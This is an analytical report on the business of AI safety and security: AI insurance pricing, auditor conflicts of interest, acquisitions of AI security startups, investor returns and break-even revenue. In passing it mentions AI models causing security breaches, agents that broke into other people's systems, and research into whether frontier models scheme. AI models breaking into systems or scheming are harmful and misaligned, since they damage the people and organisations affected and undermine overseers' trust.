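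The delay can bankrupt a startup that planned around the original date. Suppose a startup with $4 million in cash spends $250,000 a month and expected 40 customers to start paying $50,000 a year each in August 2026. Those customers would have brought in about $167,000 a month, and the cash would have lasted four years. If they all wait until December 2027, the startup loses about $2.7 million of revenue and runs out of money after 16 months, just as the duties begin. If half of them bought six months early to prepare, their $500,000 would keep it going for only two more months.

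Some of those customers may not come even then, because a high-risk system that is on the market before the deadline generally stays exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early. The exemption may not last long for AI products, because their makers change them often. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates don't depend on whether the standards are ready.

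Forecasts for this market vary with what the forecaster counts. In November 2024, the UK government estimated that 524 firms in Britain supplied AI assurance, a category that includes testing, auditing and certification. They produced about £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is roughly a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Only 84 specialised in assurance, so much of that money presumably went to consultancies and other companies with several lines of business. The government thought the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites a forecast of $276 billion by 2030 for "AI de-risking", but that figure isn't official and would be a poor basis for a testing startup's business plan.

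### How an AI insurance policy works

Armilla AI, a Toronto company founded in 2020, sells liability insurance for AI. It raised C$4.5 million in February 2024, and Torys' *Armilla AI C$4.5 million seeding funding* (2024) lists two insurers, Chaucer and Greenlight Re, among the investors. At the time, Armilla sold a performance guarantee for AI products, and it launched its liability policy in April 2025.

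Armilla's AI liability insurance applies when an AI system fails to perform as intended, for example by making a serious error or inventing facts, according to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*. In January 2026, Armilla raised its coverage limit to $25 million per organisation (Armilla AI, 2026). The policy covers third-party claims over false information, defamation, leaked data, damaged property and wrong decisions by AI agents. It also pays for a company's defence in regulatory investigations, and for fines where insuring against them is legal.

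Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. One customer's discount costs an airline almost nothing, but if a chatbot wrongly promised $300 refunds to 10,000 people, the company could face $3 million in claims. A policy of this kind might pay most of that.

Armilla is a coverholder, which means that insurers at the Lloyd's of London insurance market have authorised it to sell policies on their behalf. The insurers' syndicates pay the claims and the coverholder earns a commission, as agentinsured-eu.pages.dev's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model* explains. Chaucer, which owns part of Armilla, also underwrites its policies. Armilla can therefore sell $25 million of cover with far less than $25 million of its own, which makes insurance a realistic business for a small firm.

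A simple way to set the premium is:

**yearly premium = (yearly chance of a claim) × (average claim) ÷ (share of premiums that the insurer expects to pay out)**

If a company has a 1% chance of a $5 million claim and the insurer expects to pay out 60% of premiums in claims, the premium is about $83,000. If tests convince the insurer that the chance is only 0.5%, the premium falls by half, saving the company about $42,000. A company that wanted the test only for the discount would pay no more than that for it. Armilla has not published its premiums. AIUC ties both the price and the availability of insurance to its audit results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025).

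The firm that arranges the policy may make less profit on safer customers. Armilla includes an assessment of the AI system with every policy. If the assessment cost $10,000 and the commission were 20% of the premium, the firm would earn about $6,700 from the riskier company in the example and lose about $1,700 on the safer one. It could avoid that loss by charging separately for the assessment or spreading its cost over several years of renewals. To earn $10 million a year at the same commission rate, a firm would have to sell $50 million in annual premiums, or about 600 policies at the higher premium.

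Investors have put much more money into AIUC than into Armilla's 2024 round. Nat Friedman's fund NFDG led a $15 million investment in July 2025, and Fortune (2025) named Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among the other investors. That round valued the company at about $57 million, according to Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*. AIUC had raised another $40 million by September 2026, according to Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026). It also advertised policies covering up to $50 million in losses, which is a limit on what insurers would pay, not money AIUC has.

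Neither AIUC nor Armilla has published how much it earns from insurance or how many claims its insurers have paid. Other startups are still entering the market, including Testudo and Harbor, which raised $10 million in 2026 to combine insurance with measurements of how risky a company's agents are.

Demand for AI insurance depends partly on what ordinary policies already cover. AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is "silent", meaning it sits in conventional policies that insurers didn't price for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). A company whose existing policy would pay for an AI accident has little reason to buy separate AI cover. But that may change. According to S&P Global, large insurers including AIG and W. R. Berkley have asked regulators for permission to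 limit their liability for AI. Some people in the industry think the warnings are exaggerated and mainly help sell new policies. AIUC does sell such policies, but AIG and W. R. Berkley wouldn't be asking for limits if they thought the risk was negligible.

### Whether audits and insurance reward safety

Tomei and colleagues argue that markets can help make AI safer if they put a price on its risks. Companies hesitate to use AI because they don't know how badly it could go wrong. The paper values a project by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from its expected return:

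**risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ·σ(X)**

Here E(X) is the average return, σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies, and λ is how much the company dislikes that variation. Suppose an agent is expected to earn $2 million, with a standard deviation of $3 million, and λ is 0.5. The agent is then worth $0.5 million to the company. If insurance lowers the average return by $100,000 and the standard deviation to $2 million, the value rises to $0.9 million, so the policy is worth buying.

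The insurer can then charge safer customers less. Tomei and colleagues cite commercial building owners who installed new roofs and made other improvements to hold down rising premiums. They also think cyber insurance, though still young, has pushed companies to improve their security, because insurers charge companies with weak defences more or refuse to cover them. They don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

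Brundage and colleagues make a related argument that independent auditors should check frontier laboratories' safety claims using confidential information, and that governments should buy only from frontier companies with explicit insurance for AI risks. Two of the paper's many contributors work for AIUC, which would benefit from the insurance requirement. Most of the auditing work would be for laboratories, so it would do little for a firm that wants to avoid depending on them. But the paper's proposals for keeping auditors honest would be just as useful in the market for testing deployers' systems.

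#### When the customer chooses the auditor

Auditors of deployers' agents have the same reason to be lenient as assessors paid by laboratories. Zeltser says that competition between auditors who promise quick, easy reports has already damaged the credibility of SOC 2 reports on data handling. Under AIUC-1, the company also chooses its own auditor, so it can look for one who will review its paperwork more leniently. But AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so the company can't choose a tester who would use easier attacks.

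AIUC has a larger conflict of interest, because it both certifies agents and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. It also decides who may act as an auditor, whereas outside bodies accredit the firms that certify companies under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous.

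AIUC's founders reply that losses on agents they have certified would hurt AIUC directly. How much depends on AIUC's share of each loss, and according to its ElevenLabs announcement, "leading insurers" offer the policy. Even if AIUC bore the full loss, it might still profit from lenient testing. Suppose it earns $60,000 a year in fees and commission from one agent, and a lenient test adds a 1% chance of a $5 million loss. The extra expected loss is $50,000, so AIUC would still make more by issuing the certificate. The insurers are probably a stronger check, because they could stop accepting AIUC's certificates if certified agents kept causing claims.

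Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. They think auditing urgently needs new ways of paying auditors. These changes would make certificates more trustworthy, but a startup would have to meet the accreditation requirements before it could sell an audit, which would favour established firms like Schellman.

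#### When insurers have no loss records

Insurers have very few records of accidents caused by AI agents, so they can't yet tell whether certified agents cause fewer claims. Car insurers, by comparison, know how often drivers crash because they have records of millions of drivers.

Insurers may need many years to find out whether certification reduces claims. If 1% of uncertified customers make a claim each year and certification halves that rate, an insurer would need about 4,700 customer-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With 500 certified and 500 uncertified customers, that would take more than nine years, and the agents in use by then would have little in common with those at the start.

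Insurers could learn sooner whether certification works by tracking small failures, such as an agent issuing a wrong refund. If 20% of uncertified customers had such a failure each year and certification halved that rate, about 200 customers in each group would be enough to detect the difference within a year. But customers would have to report failures that cost them little, perhaps in return for a lower premium. Small failures would also have to predict large ones. Until such data exist, a discount for certified agents rests on the insurer's opinion of the test.

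Many claims may also arrive at once. Tomei and colleagues warn that many companies build on the same few models, so one flaw could cause failures across several industries. An insurer with 1,000 customers like the one with the $83,000 premium would collect $83 million a year and expect ten claims costing $50 million in total. If a single flaw in a popular model caused 200 claims of that average size, the insurer would owe $1 billion. AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion in direct damage.

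Insurers cap their payouts to limit their own losses, but the caps also weaken the reward for safety. An insurer that will pay at most $25 million loses the same amount whether an accident does $25 million of damage or $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to offer a discount for a safeguard that only reduces damage above $25 million.

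## Competition from larger vendors, and sale of the company as the investors' return

A startup that sells monitoring or testing to deployers competes with security companies that already supply the same customers. Those companies are also the most likely to acquire it, and since 2024 they have bought about a dozen startups that protect AI systems. Such a sale can matter more to investors than the startup's revenue.

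### Why a bundled monitor is cheap to sell

Bundling means selling a new product as an addition to one the customer already has. A security vendor with software on every laptop can send out AI monitoring as an update. The customer's staff have already vetted the vendor and signed a contract with it, and they can see the results on a screen they already use, while a startup has none of these advantages.

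Suppose a customer would pay $100,000 a year for monitoring that costs $40,000 a year to supply. A startup spends $80,000 on salespeople and trials to win the customer, while a larger vendor spends $10,000 to add monitoring to its existing contract with the customer.

| | Startup | Vendor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of making the sale | $80,000 | $10,000 |
| Time to recover it at a price of $100,000 a year | 16 months | 2 months |
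| Time to recover it at a price of $50,000 a year | 8 years | 1 year |

The vendor could halve the price and still do reasonably well, but the startup couldn't. The vendor might even give the monitor away to protect its other sales. If the customer pays $1 million a year for the vendor's other products at a 77% gross margin, a free monitor that makes renewal 6 percentage points more likely is worth about $46,000 a year in expected gross profit, which is more than the monitor costs to supply.

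A vendor that gives monitoring away as part of a bundle still pays for a model to read what the agents do, so it has a reason to use a strong model sparingly. This leaves room for a more thorough product such as Apollo's Watcher, if Apollo can show customers that the difference is worth paying for.

Companies have been buying their security tools from fewer vendors. *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (Zabelin, 2025) cites Morningstar figures, apparently averages per company, in which the number of security tools rose from 60 to 79 between 2018 and 2023 while the number of vendors fell from 16 to 12. More than 90% of customers stay with their security vendor each year, so a startup that loses a customer to a competitor may wait many years for another chance. Still, the 14 publicly traded vendors in the analysis earned only 18% of the industry's worldwide revenue in 2023, so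 smaller companies evidently find customers too.

### Who can add AI monitoring

Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest security vendors, has more than 125 million sensors on its customers' networks, devices and cloud systems. Its AI security product, Prisma AIRS, passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue within a year of its general release, chief executive Nikesh Arora said in the company's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The product had more than 800 customers, up from just over 300 a quarter earlier. Average annual recurring revenue was therefore roughly $125,000 per customer.

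Some of this growth came from bundling. A payments company committed a high seven-figure sum to Prisma AIRS as part of a $53 million agreement for several products. The largest Prisma AIRS sale up to June, worth over $20 million, was to a consulting firm that already used Palo Alto's platform, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). But that firm worked with Palo Alto on the purchase for several months, so even a vendor with an existing contract can't always sell quickly.

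SentinelOne, a smaller vendor whose main product protects laptops and servers, launched Purple AI, an add-on assistant for security analysts, in 2024. A year later, customers were adding it to more than 30% of the licences SentinelOne sold. The company also offers a licence that covers its whole platform, so a customer can turn on another product without negotiating a new contract.

SentinelOne's chief executive, Tomer Weingarten, nevertheless criticises bundling. In The Motley Fool's *SentinelOne (S) Q2 2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), he argues, presumably about competitors' bundles, that a bundle of loosely connected products leaves the customer with the same complexity. He also said that SentinelOne keeps winning customers who want only AI security, and then sells them other products. This is somewhat encouraging for startups, because these customers will buy AI security separately.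 But a startup with one product can't accept as little profit on the first sale as SentinelOne can, because it has nothing else to sell them.

Cloud platforms run many of their customers' agents, so they can check an agent's actions without installing anything on a laptop. So far they have left some of this work to other companies. SentinelOne has connected its protection to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, and Snowflake has built Gray Swan's protection into its data platform. A platform can therefore bring a startup customers until it develops its own version or chooses a larger supplier.

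The laboratories were selling cyber-defence tools by September 2026. Newcomer's *OpenAI & Anthropic Could Profit from Cyber-Defense Tools* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, led a session on the cyber abilities of the company's Astra model on the day of its release. These tools mostly find and repair weaknesses in software, so they compete more directly with security testers than with agent monitors. Erik Bernhardsson, a co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Modal, said Modal was using the laboratories' models to replace some of its expensive outside consultants.

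This may affect monitoring firms through their customers' budgets. Newcomer cites a report that companies were shifting security spending towards AI tools and away from older software, including SentinelOne's. Another founder pointed out that many of the weaknesses these tools fix are in old systems, so spending could fall again after a large clean-up. Some customers may also dislike buying protection from the companies whose agents broke into other people's systems that summer.

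Arora thinks security vendors will keep an advantage because the laboratories' models alone raise too many false alarms, often around 25%, and lack the data his company's sensors collect. He has a commercial interest in this view, but the laboratories do buy from his company. One frontier laboratory pays Palo Alto more than $200 million a year for software that monitors its computing clusters, which is more than the price of some of the startups in the next table.

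New startups, such as Opsin and Outerlimit, also keep entering the market. By Zabelin's count, companies building AI-driven security tools accounted for just over half of all venture investments in cybersecurity in 2025, though that includes firms that use AI to protect ordinary networks. The competition makes it harder to charge a high price and gives large vendors many monitoring firms to choose from if they want to buy one.

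### What the vendors paid

*Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, by the research firm Forrester, examines eight acquisitions made within 18 months. Forrester thinks the buyers wanted specialists and a product they could sell soon, and above all didn't want to be the only large vendor with nothing to offer in AI security. The sellers were worried about tight security budgets and how expensive it is for a small firm to comply with each country's rules.

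Only two of the eight prices are official. F5, which sells software for delivering and protecting applications, announced it would pay $180 million for CalypsoAI. SentinelOne (2025) gave investors a price of about $180 million for Prompt Security. Palo Alto didn't disclose what it paid for Protect AI, and SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire AI Security Firm Protect AI* relies on an estimate from the Israeli newspaper Globes. The other reported prices come from Forrester. The table also includes the later and much larger purchase of Applied Compute, which isn't a security firm.

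| Company bought | Buyer | Year announced | Price | Official or reported? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | 2024 | About $500 million | Reported |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | 2025 | $650–700 million | Reported |
| Apex Security | Tenable | 2025 | About $105 million | Reported |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | 2025 | About $180 million | Official |
| Aim Security | Cato Networks | 2025 | $300–350 million | Reported |
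| CalypsoAI | F5 | 2025 | $180 million | Official |
| Lakera | Check Point | 2025 | About $300 million | Reported |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | 2025 | $260 million | Reported |
| Applied Compute | Palo Alto Networks | 2026 | $4.5 billion in shares | Official |

The reported prices could be quite inaccurate. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) reports that Globes had put the price of Prompt Security at $250–300 million, 39–67% more than the official figure. The difference might be shares promised to employees who stayed, or Globes's sources might have been wrong. For Protect AI, AIM Research's *AI Has to Be Secured by Design Says Palo Alto CEO* gives the price only as "over $500 million".

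Most of these firms sold fairly conventional security software. Prompt Security, for example, installs a browser extension that shows which AI services a company's employees use. The company can then block a service or filter out confidential data before it leaves. The prices paid for these firms are therefore a reasonable guide to the value of Gray Swan or Apollo's monitoring business, but they are much less useful for estimating what a buyer would pay for a firm that interprets biology models.

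A vendor that has bought one AI security firm may still need another. After Protect AI, Palo Alto bought Koi, which protects the AI tools on employees' computers, and Portkey, whose software carries the traffic between a company's agents and the models they use. Each purchase filled a gap that appeared as customers moved from chatbots to agents. A startup with something the vendors lack can probably still find a buyer, but one that offers another prompt filter would struggle to get the prices paid in 2025, because most large vendors now have their own.

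### How much the acquired firms earned

The buyers' statements to their shareholders are the best evidence on this market, and they suggest that some of the acquired firms were earning very little. SentinelOne expected Prompt Security to add "immaterial" revenue and annual recurring revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2026. SentinelOne would own the firm for only part of that year, which explains the low revenue but not the low annual recurring revenue, since that doesn't depend on the length of ownership.

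SentinelOne had just passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, 1% of which is $10 million. If Prompt Security had $5 million in annual recurring revenue, SentinelOne paid 36 times that. SentinelOne also expected the purchase to reduce its operating margin for the year by 0.8 percentage points, or around $8 million on revenue of about $1 billion. That reduction would come from only a few months of ownership, so Prompt Security was probably far from profitable.

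F5 likewise expected CalypsoAI to be immaterial to its revenue and operating results. F5 is about three times the size of SentinelOne, so CalypsoAI could have had somewhat more revenue than Prompt Security and still been immaterial. Revenue of $20 million a year would be good for a startup but would make little difference to F5's shareholders.

The buyers hoped to sell these products to their own customers. SentinelOne's combined annual recurring revenue from Prompt Security and Purple AI tripled in the year to July 2026, and Weingarten called Prompt Security the fastest-growing part of the platform. He expected the combined figure to pass $100 million, which it had not yet done. SentinelOne doesn't report the two products separately, and Purple AI had a head start, so Prompt Security may account for much less than half. According to CTech's *SentinelOne's $24.4 million restructuring charge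 hits profits as AI security ARR triples*, AI security is still considerably smaller than SentinelOne's established businesses.

Prisma AIRS accounted for about 1% of the $9.1 billion in annual recurring revenue from Palo Alto's newer security products. Not all of Prisma AIRS's revenue can be attributed to Protect AI, because Palo Alto had already launched the product when it completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025 (Palo Alto Networks, 2025), and it later added technology from other acquisitions. Protect AI's roughly 120 employees had built a useful product, but Palo Alto's thousands of existing customers made it much easier to sell.

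A vendor may have good reason to pay so much for so little revenue. Palo Alto's annual recurring revenue from newer products grew from about $5.6 billion to $9.1 billion in a year. If customers had taken 2% of the original $5.6 billion to a competitor with better AI security, Palo Alto would have lost about $112 million a year. Preventing that loss for six years would preserve about as much revenue as the reported price of Protect AI, even if nobody paid extra for its product.

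That reasoning helped startups while the vendors were in a hurry. It also means that a sale for several hundred million dollars doesn't show that the startup was profitable or could have become profitable on its own.

### What the investors received

Dividing a firm's sale price by the money it had raised gives a rough idea of the investors' return. CalypsoAI had raised more than $40 million, so its $180 million price was less than 4.5 times that. Protect AI had raised about $108 million, and its reported price of $650 million was about six times that. Globes reported a price of up to $300 million for Prompt Security, which was more than ten times the money raised, so the firm must have raised less than $30 million. The official price was therefore more than six times the money raised.

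These ratios overstate what investors earned, because founders and employees own part of the company. For a single investor, ignoring special rights:

**multiple = share of the company owned at the sale × sale price ÷ money invested**

CalypsoAI's main investor, Paladin Capital Group (2025), put in more than $27 million and promised its own backers "excellent returns", but didn't say how much of CalypsoAI it owned. A 35% stake would have paid $63 million, or 2.3 times its investment, and a 45% stake would have paid three times its investment. Paladin first invested in 2020, so part of its money had been invested for five years.

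Early investors usually do much better than late ones because they buy at a lower valuation. The following invented company raises money three times, at valuations of $20 million, $75 million and $400 million. Each new round creates new shares, which reduces the earlier investors' percentages.

| Round | Money invested | Share bought | Share left at the sale | Received if sold for $650 million | Received if sold for $200 million |
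| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $4 million | 20% | 13.6% | $88 million (22 times) | $22 million (5.6 times) |
| Second | $15 million | 20% | 17% | $111 million (7.4 times) | $28 million (1.9 times) |
| Third | $60 million | 15% | 15% | $98 million (1.6 times) | $60 million (1 time) |

The last column assumes a common clause in venture contracts that lets investors take their original money back instead of their percentage. The third group's 15% of a $200 million sale would be only $30 million, so it takes back the $60 million it invested and breaks even. The others divide the remaining $140 million.

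Protect AI's late investors were in much the same position as the third group. The company raised $60 million in August 2024 at a reported valuation of $400 million, so a sale at $650 million returned about 1.6 times their investment in less than a year. That is an excellent return, but most of a venture fund's investments fail or do poorly, and a few have to return ten times their cost or more to make up for the rest. Only the early investors in a company like Protect AI have much chance of that.

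A founder who raises less money therefore has more acceptable exits. Baseten, which hosts open-weight models, bought Blaxel for roughly $300 million in September 2026, Newcomer heard. Blaxel, which makes isolated environments where agents can run code, had raised $7.3 million less than a year earlier. If its seed investors owned 20%, they would have received about $60 million, or eight times their money. Some investors had avoided this kind of startup because they expected large customers to build the technology themselves.

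A list of acquisitions leaves out the startups that failed. Suppose investors put $30 million into each of 40 AI security firms and own half of every one. Eight of the firms sell for $300 million each, and the other 32 return nothing. Each sale price is ten times the money the firm raised, but investors have put in $1.2 billion and received $1.2 billion, so they have made no profit, even before allowing for the years they waited. Nobody has published a full count of failed AI safety and security startups, so the average return could be well below what one would estimate from the table.

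### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

The highest price anyone has discussed for an AI safety startup came from a frontier laboratory. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was trying to understand how its models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times, The Information reported in November. One senior executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making another commercial arrangement, according to IT之家's account of the report.

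The two companies never agreed on a sale. Goodfire's managers preferred to keep selling to several AI developers, which would have been difficult as an OpenAI subsidiary because Google and Anthropic were unlikely to let one inspect their training runs. Staying independent was the better choice if four developers would each pay enough to add $2 billion to Goodfire's value, for a total of $8 billion, but $5 billion was a generous price if only OpenAI was that interested.

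The figure is one executive's suggestion, described by unnamed sources, so it doesn't prove what Goodfire is worth. But it is about twice the combined price of the eight security firms Forrester listed, and Goodfire's known work for companies like Rakuten and Prima Mente can't explain it. OpenAI was presumably interested in what Goodfire's researchers and tools could do for its own models.

A frontier laboratory can matter to a safety firm as a possible buyer, even if it isn't a customer, supplier or shareholder. Suppose a firm earns $20 million a year, all from deployers and research institutes, and a security vendor would pay ten times that, or $200 million, to own it. If a frontier laboratory would pay $5 billion, 96% of the firm's sale price depends on the laboratory, although none of its revenue does. That part of the price could disappear if the laboratory's own researchers caught up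 or the laboratory lost interest after a crisis passed, even if the firm's sales were growing.

Goodfire's most recent investors are especially exposed to this. They bought shares at a $1.25 billion valuation, far above the highest reported price for any of the security firms in the table. If Goodfire sold for even $700 million, they would at best get their money back. To make a profit, they need a stock-market listing or a buyer that wants more than a security feature.

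Palo Alto's $4.5 billion agreement to buy Applied Compute suggests that such a buyer doesn't have to be a frontier laboratory. Applied Compute gives companies a place to train, adapt and run open-weight models. Palo Alto wants to offer its customers secure versions of such models, according to Palo Alto Networks (2026). Arora told investors that, if it works, this "could be bigger than what we do", as Asianet Newsable's *PANW Stock Soars 11% After-Hours On Q1 Earnings Beat, $4.5B Acquisition Announcement* (2026) reported. Goodfire's debugging tools are for similar customers, so a vendor that hosts their models might want to own the tools as well. But interpretability is less essential to these customers than a way to train models, which they need in order to adapt them. Palo Alto is also paying in its own shares, which had risen about 81% since the start of the year, making a high price easier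 to offer.

The choice of buyer also affects what happens to the safety research. A laboratory could use Goodfire's work on the internals of large models, though its competitors might lose access to that work. Apollo would have a harder choice, because nobody would regard it as an independent evaluator of OpenAI if OpenAI owned it. A security vendor could buy Apollo for its monitor without creating that conflict, but would have little commercial reason to keep paying researchers to study whether frontier models scheme.

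## Whether such a firm can become profitable

A safety startup can cover its costs and still be a poor investment. Investors who bought shares at a high valuation get a good return only if the company becomes worth several times that valuation, which can require more than ten times the revenue it needs to break even.

### Break-even revenue

Fixed costs are those that don't change with sales. A firm breaks even when its gross profit equals them:

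**break-even revenue = fixed costs ÷ gross margin**

A hypothetical firm with fixed costs of $60 million a year, including $40 million for research, would need $80 million in annual revenue to break even if it sold software at a 75% gross margin. That is about 6,700 seats at $12,000 each per year, the full price of Goodfire's debugging tool Silico. If it instead sold research engagements at a 40% margin, it would need $150 million a year, or 150 engagements at $1 million each. If it sold both, 50 engagements would bring in $20 million of gross profit and about 4,400 seats the other $40 million.

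The firm would struggle to staff 150 engagements. At a 40% margin, each costs $600,000 to deliver. If $100,000 of that pays for computing and the rest pays for researchers at $300,000 a year each, the firm needs 250 researchers for customers' projects alone. Goodfire doesn't seem to be planning anything on that scale. When it announced its February 2026 funding, it described its partnerships as selective and invited only a few more customers to develop custom models with it.

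Software needs fewer people, but a 75% margin is ambitious for a product that runs on other companies' models. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, estimates that Anthropic's gross margin is about 44%, compared with 70% at Microsoft and ServiceNow, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Could Steal SpaceX’s IPO Crown*. Silico's margin was probably lower than Anthropic's in August, when Goodfire said it wasn't making significant money at that price. If each seat cost $9,000 a year to supply, the margin would be 25%, and the invented firm would need 20,000 seats to break even.

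The firm also has to become profitable before its money runs out. Suppose it starts with $200 million and sells software at a 75% margin. Revenue is $13 million in the first year, $33 million in the second, $60 million in the third and $80 million in the fourth. It loses about $100 million before it breaks even, so about half its money is left. If it spends two years instead of one at each of the first three revenue levels, it loses $200 million and runs out of money just as it breaks even.

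### Spending less on research

Research is the invented firm's largest fixed cost, so its managers will be tempted to cut it.

| Research spending | Total fixed costs | Break-even revenue at a 75% margin | Break-even revenue at a 40% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $80 million | $100 million | $133 million | $250 million |
| $40 million | $60 million | $80 million | $150 million |
| $20 million | $40 million | $53 million | $100 million |
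| None | $20 million | $27 million | $50 million |

A software firm that was breaking even on $80 million of revenue would make a $40 million profit in the first year after it stopped all research. What happens next depends on how quickly its customers leave:

| Year without research | Profit if 10% of revenue is lost each year | Profit if 40% is lost each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | $40 million | $40 million |
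| Second | $34 million | $16 million |
| Third | $29 million | $2 million |
| Fourth | $24 million | −$7 million |

Established security vendors keep more than 90% of their customers each year, so a 10% annual loss is realistic for them. Zabelin attributes this retention to the trouble and risk of replacing a company's main security software. An interpretability firm would probably lose customers faster, because its probes would soon be out of date.

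Several startups that began by monitoring machine-learning models in general, including Arthur and Arize, later had to spend a lot of time adapting their services to language models, according to Ho's 2023 post on for-profit alignment companies. Each had raised roughly $50–100 million. Ho expected them to face strong competition from Datadog and New Relic, which monitor ordinary software and already had the customers.

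A firm can cut some kinds of research more safely than others. If Goodfire stopped studying how neural networks work in general, customers might not notice for years, but they would notice within months if its tools didn't support the latest models. General research still has commercial value, because it can produce methods that competitors lack and it attracts researchers. Keeping staff is one of the biggest challenges for new AI research companies, according to an article reposted by Low (2026). If Goodfire's best researchers left because they could no longer do the work they came for, it would struggle to deliver its $1 million engagements.

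Donors could pay for part of the research, as they still do at Apollo. A $10 million yearly grant would cut the revenue the hypothetical software firm needs by about $13 million. But donors may not want to subsidise a company whose investors keep the profit.

### What Goodfire's investors need

Goodfire announced three funding rounds between August 2024 and February 2026. Menlo Ventures led the $50 million round in April 2025, as SVDaily reported, and B Capital led the $150 million round in February 2026. Investors in both rounds included Menlo, Lightspeed and Wing. Those named only in the later round included Salesforce's venture arm, DFJ Growth and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The three rounds add up to $207 million, but Bloomberg's Torrence gives a total of $209 million in *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, so Goodfire may have raised a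 little more before or between the announced rounds.

If the $1.25 billion valuation includes the new money, the February investors bought 12% of the company for $150 million. Goodfire would have to be worth $3.75 billion for them to triple their money and $12.5 billion for them to make ten times their money. Tripling it over seven years would be a return of about 17% a year.

Buyers often value a software company at a multiple of its yearly revenue. At a multiple of ten, Goodfire would need yearly revenue of $1.25 billion for the tenfold return and $375 million for the threefold one. The venture capital firm NEA reports in its article *The AI Neolab Wild West* that the top tenth of software companies trade at about 15–18 times the next year's revenue, and the rest at about 3–6 times.

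| Price as a multiple of yearly revenue | Revenue needed for a threefold return | Revenue needed for a tenfold return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $1.25 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 6 | $625 million | $2.1 billion |
| 10 | $375 million | $1.25 billion |
| 15 | $250 million | $833 million |
| 18 | $208 million | $694 million |

These figures assume that Goodfire never issues more shares. If later funding rounds reduced the February investors' stake from 12% to 8.4%, Goodfire would have to be worth $17.9 billion to return ten times their money and $5.4 billion to return three times. An OpenAI executive reportedly suggested a price of over $5 billion, which would have given the February investors about four times their money within a year. That price is far higher than any published figure for Goodfire's sales could justify.

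A company that earns its money from research engagements should also sell for a lower multiple of revenue. At a 75% gross margin, ten times revenue is 13.3 times gross profit. A buyer who paid the same multiple of gross profit for a company with a 40% margin would pay only 5.3 times revenue. Goodfire would then need about $2.3 billion in annual revenue for the tenfold return, or 2,300 engagements at $1 million each. Investors don't always make this adjustment. In Newcomer's *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status*, an investor in companies that host AI models complains that venture capitalists apply a revenue multiple and seem to assume that margins don't matter.

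The hypothetical firm that breaks even on $80 million in annual revenue would be worth $800 million at ten times revenue. That is a good business by most standards, and its founders could run it for decades. But if its last investors had bought in at a $1.25 billion valuation, their shares would have lost more than a third of their value. Even at 15 times revenue, the firm would be worth slightly less than that valuation.

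Revenue and valuation figures need checking before anyone uses them in such calculations. In October 2026, AI shares fell on reports that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was $20 billion lower than the widely quoted $70 billion. Newcomer's *Competing ARR Estimates & Fuzzy Valuation Math in the Spotlight* explains that the two figures differed because, when a partner resells the models, revenue can be counted as the full price customers pay or only the part OpenAI keeps. Goodfire could face the same choice with the monitors it offers through Baseten. If Baseten's customers paid $10 million a year for them and Goodfire kept $6 million, Goodfire could report either figure. At a valuation of ten times revenue, the choice would change its apparent value by $40 million.

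Newcomer also says that startups increasingly sell shares at more than one valuation in the same deal, partly for appearances. An investor who paid the lower price needs less growth than the announced valuation suggests.

### How much companies spend on AI safety and security

Based on comparisons with finance and cybersecurity, Ho guessed in 2023 that companies would spend a "mid to high single digit" percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. If that means 5–9%, the amount depends mostly on what counts as AI spending.

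The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in August that companies would spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026, the closest current figure for the kind of spending he had in mind. The forecast covers software that protects AI applications, controls how employees use AI, manages compliance and filters traffic to models. It leaves out much of what safety startups sell, including insurance and interpretability research for scientists.

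| What counts as AI spending | Amount | Spending on securing AI, as a share | What 5–9% would be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything, including chips, data centres and devices | $2.6 trillion | 0.1% | $130–234 billion |
| Everything except infrastructure | $1.16 trillion | 0.2% | $58–105 billion |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's annualised revenue | About $115 billion | 2.5% | $6–10 billion |
| AI models and platforms | $64 billion | 4.4% | $3–6 billion |

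Gartner (2026) published the figures for the first two rows in May. The total counts some things twice, such as a chip and the server that contains it, so it overstates what customers pay. The last row is Gartner's (2026) July forecast of what users will spend on models and the platforms for building with them.

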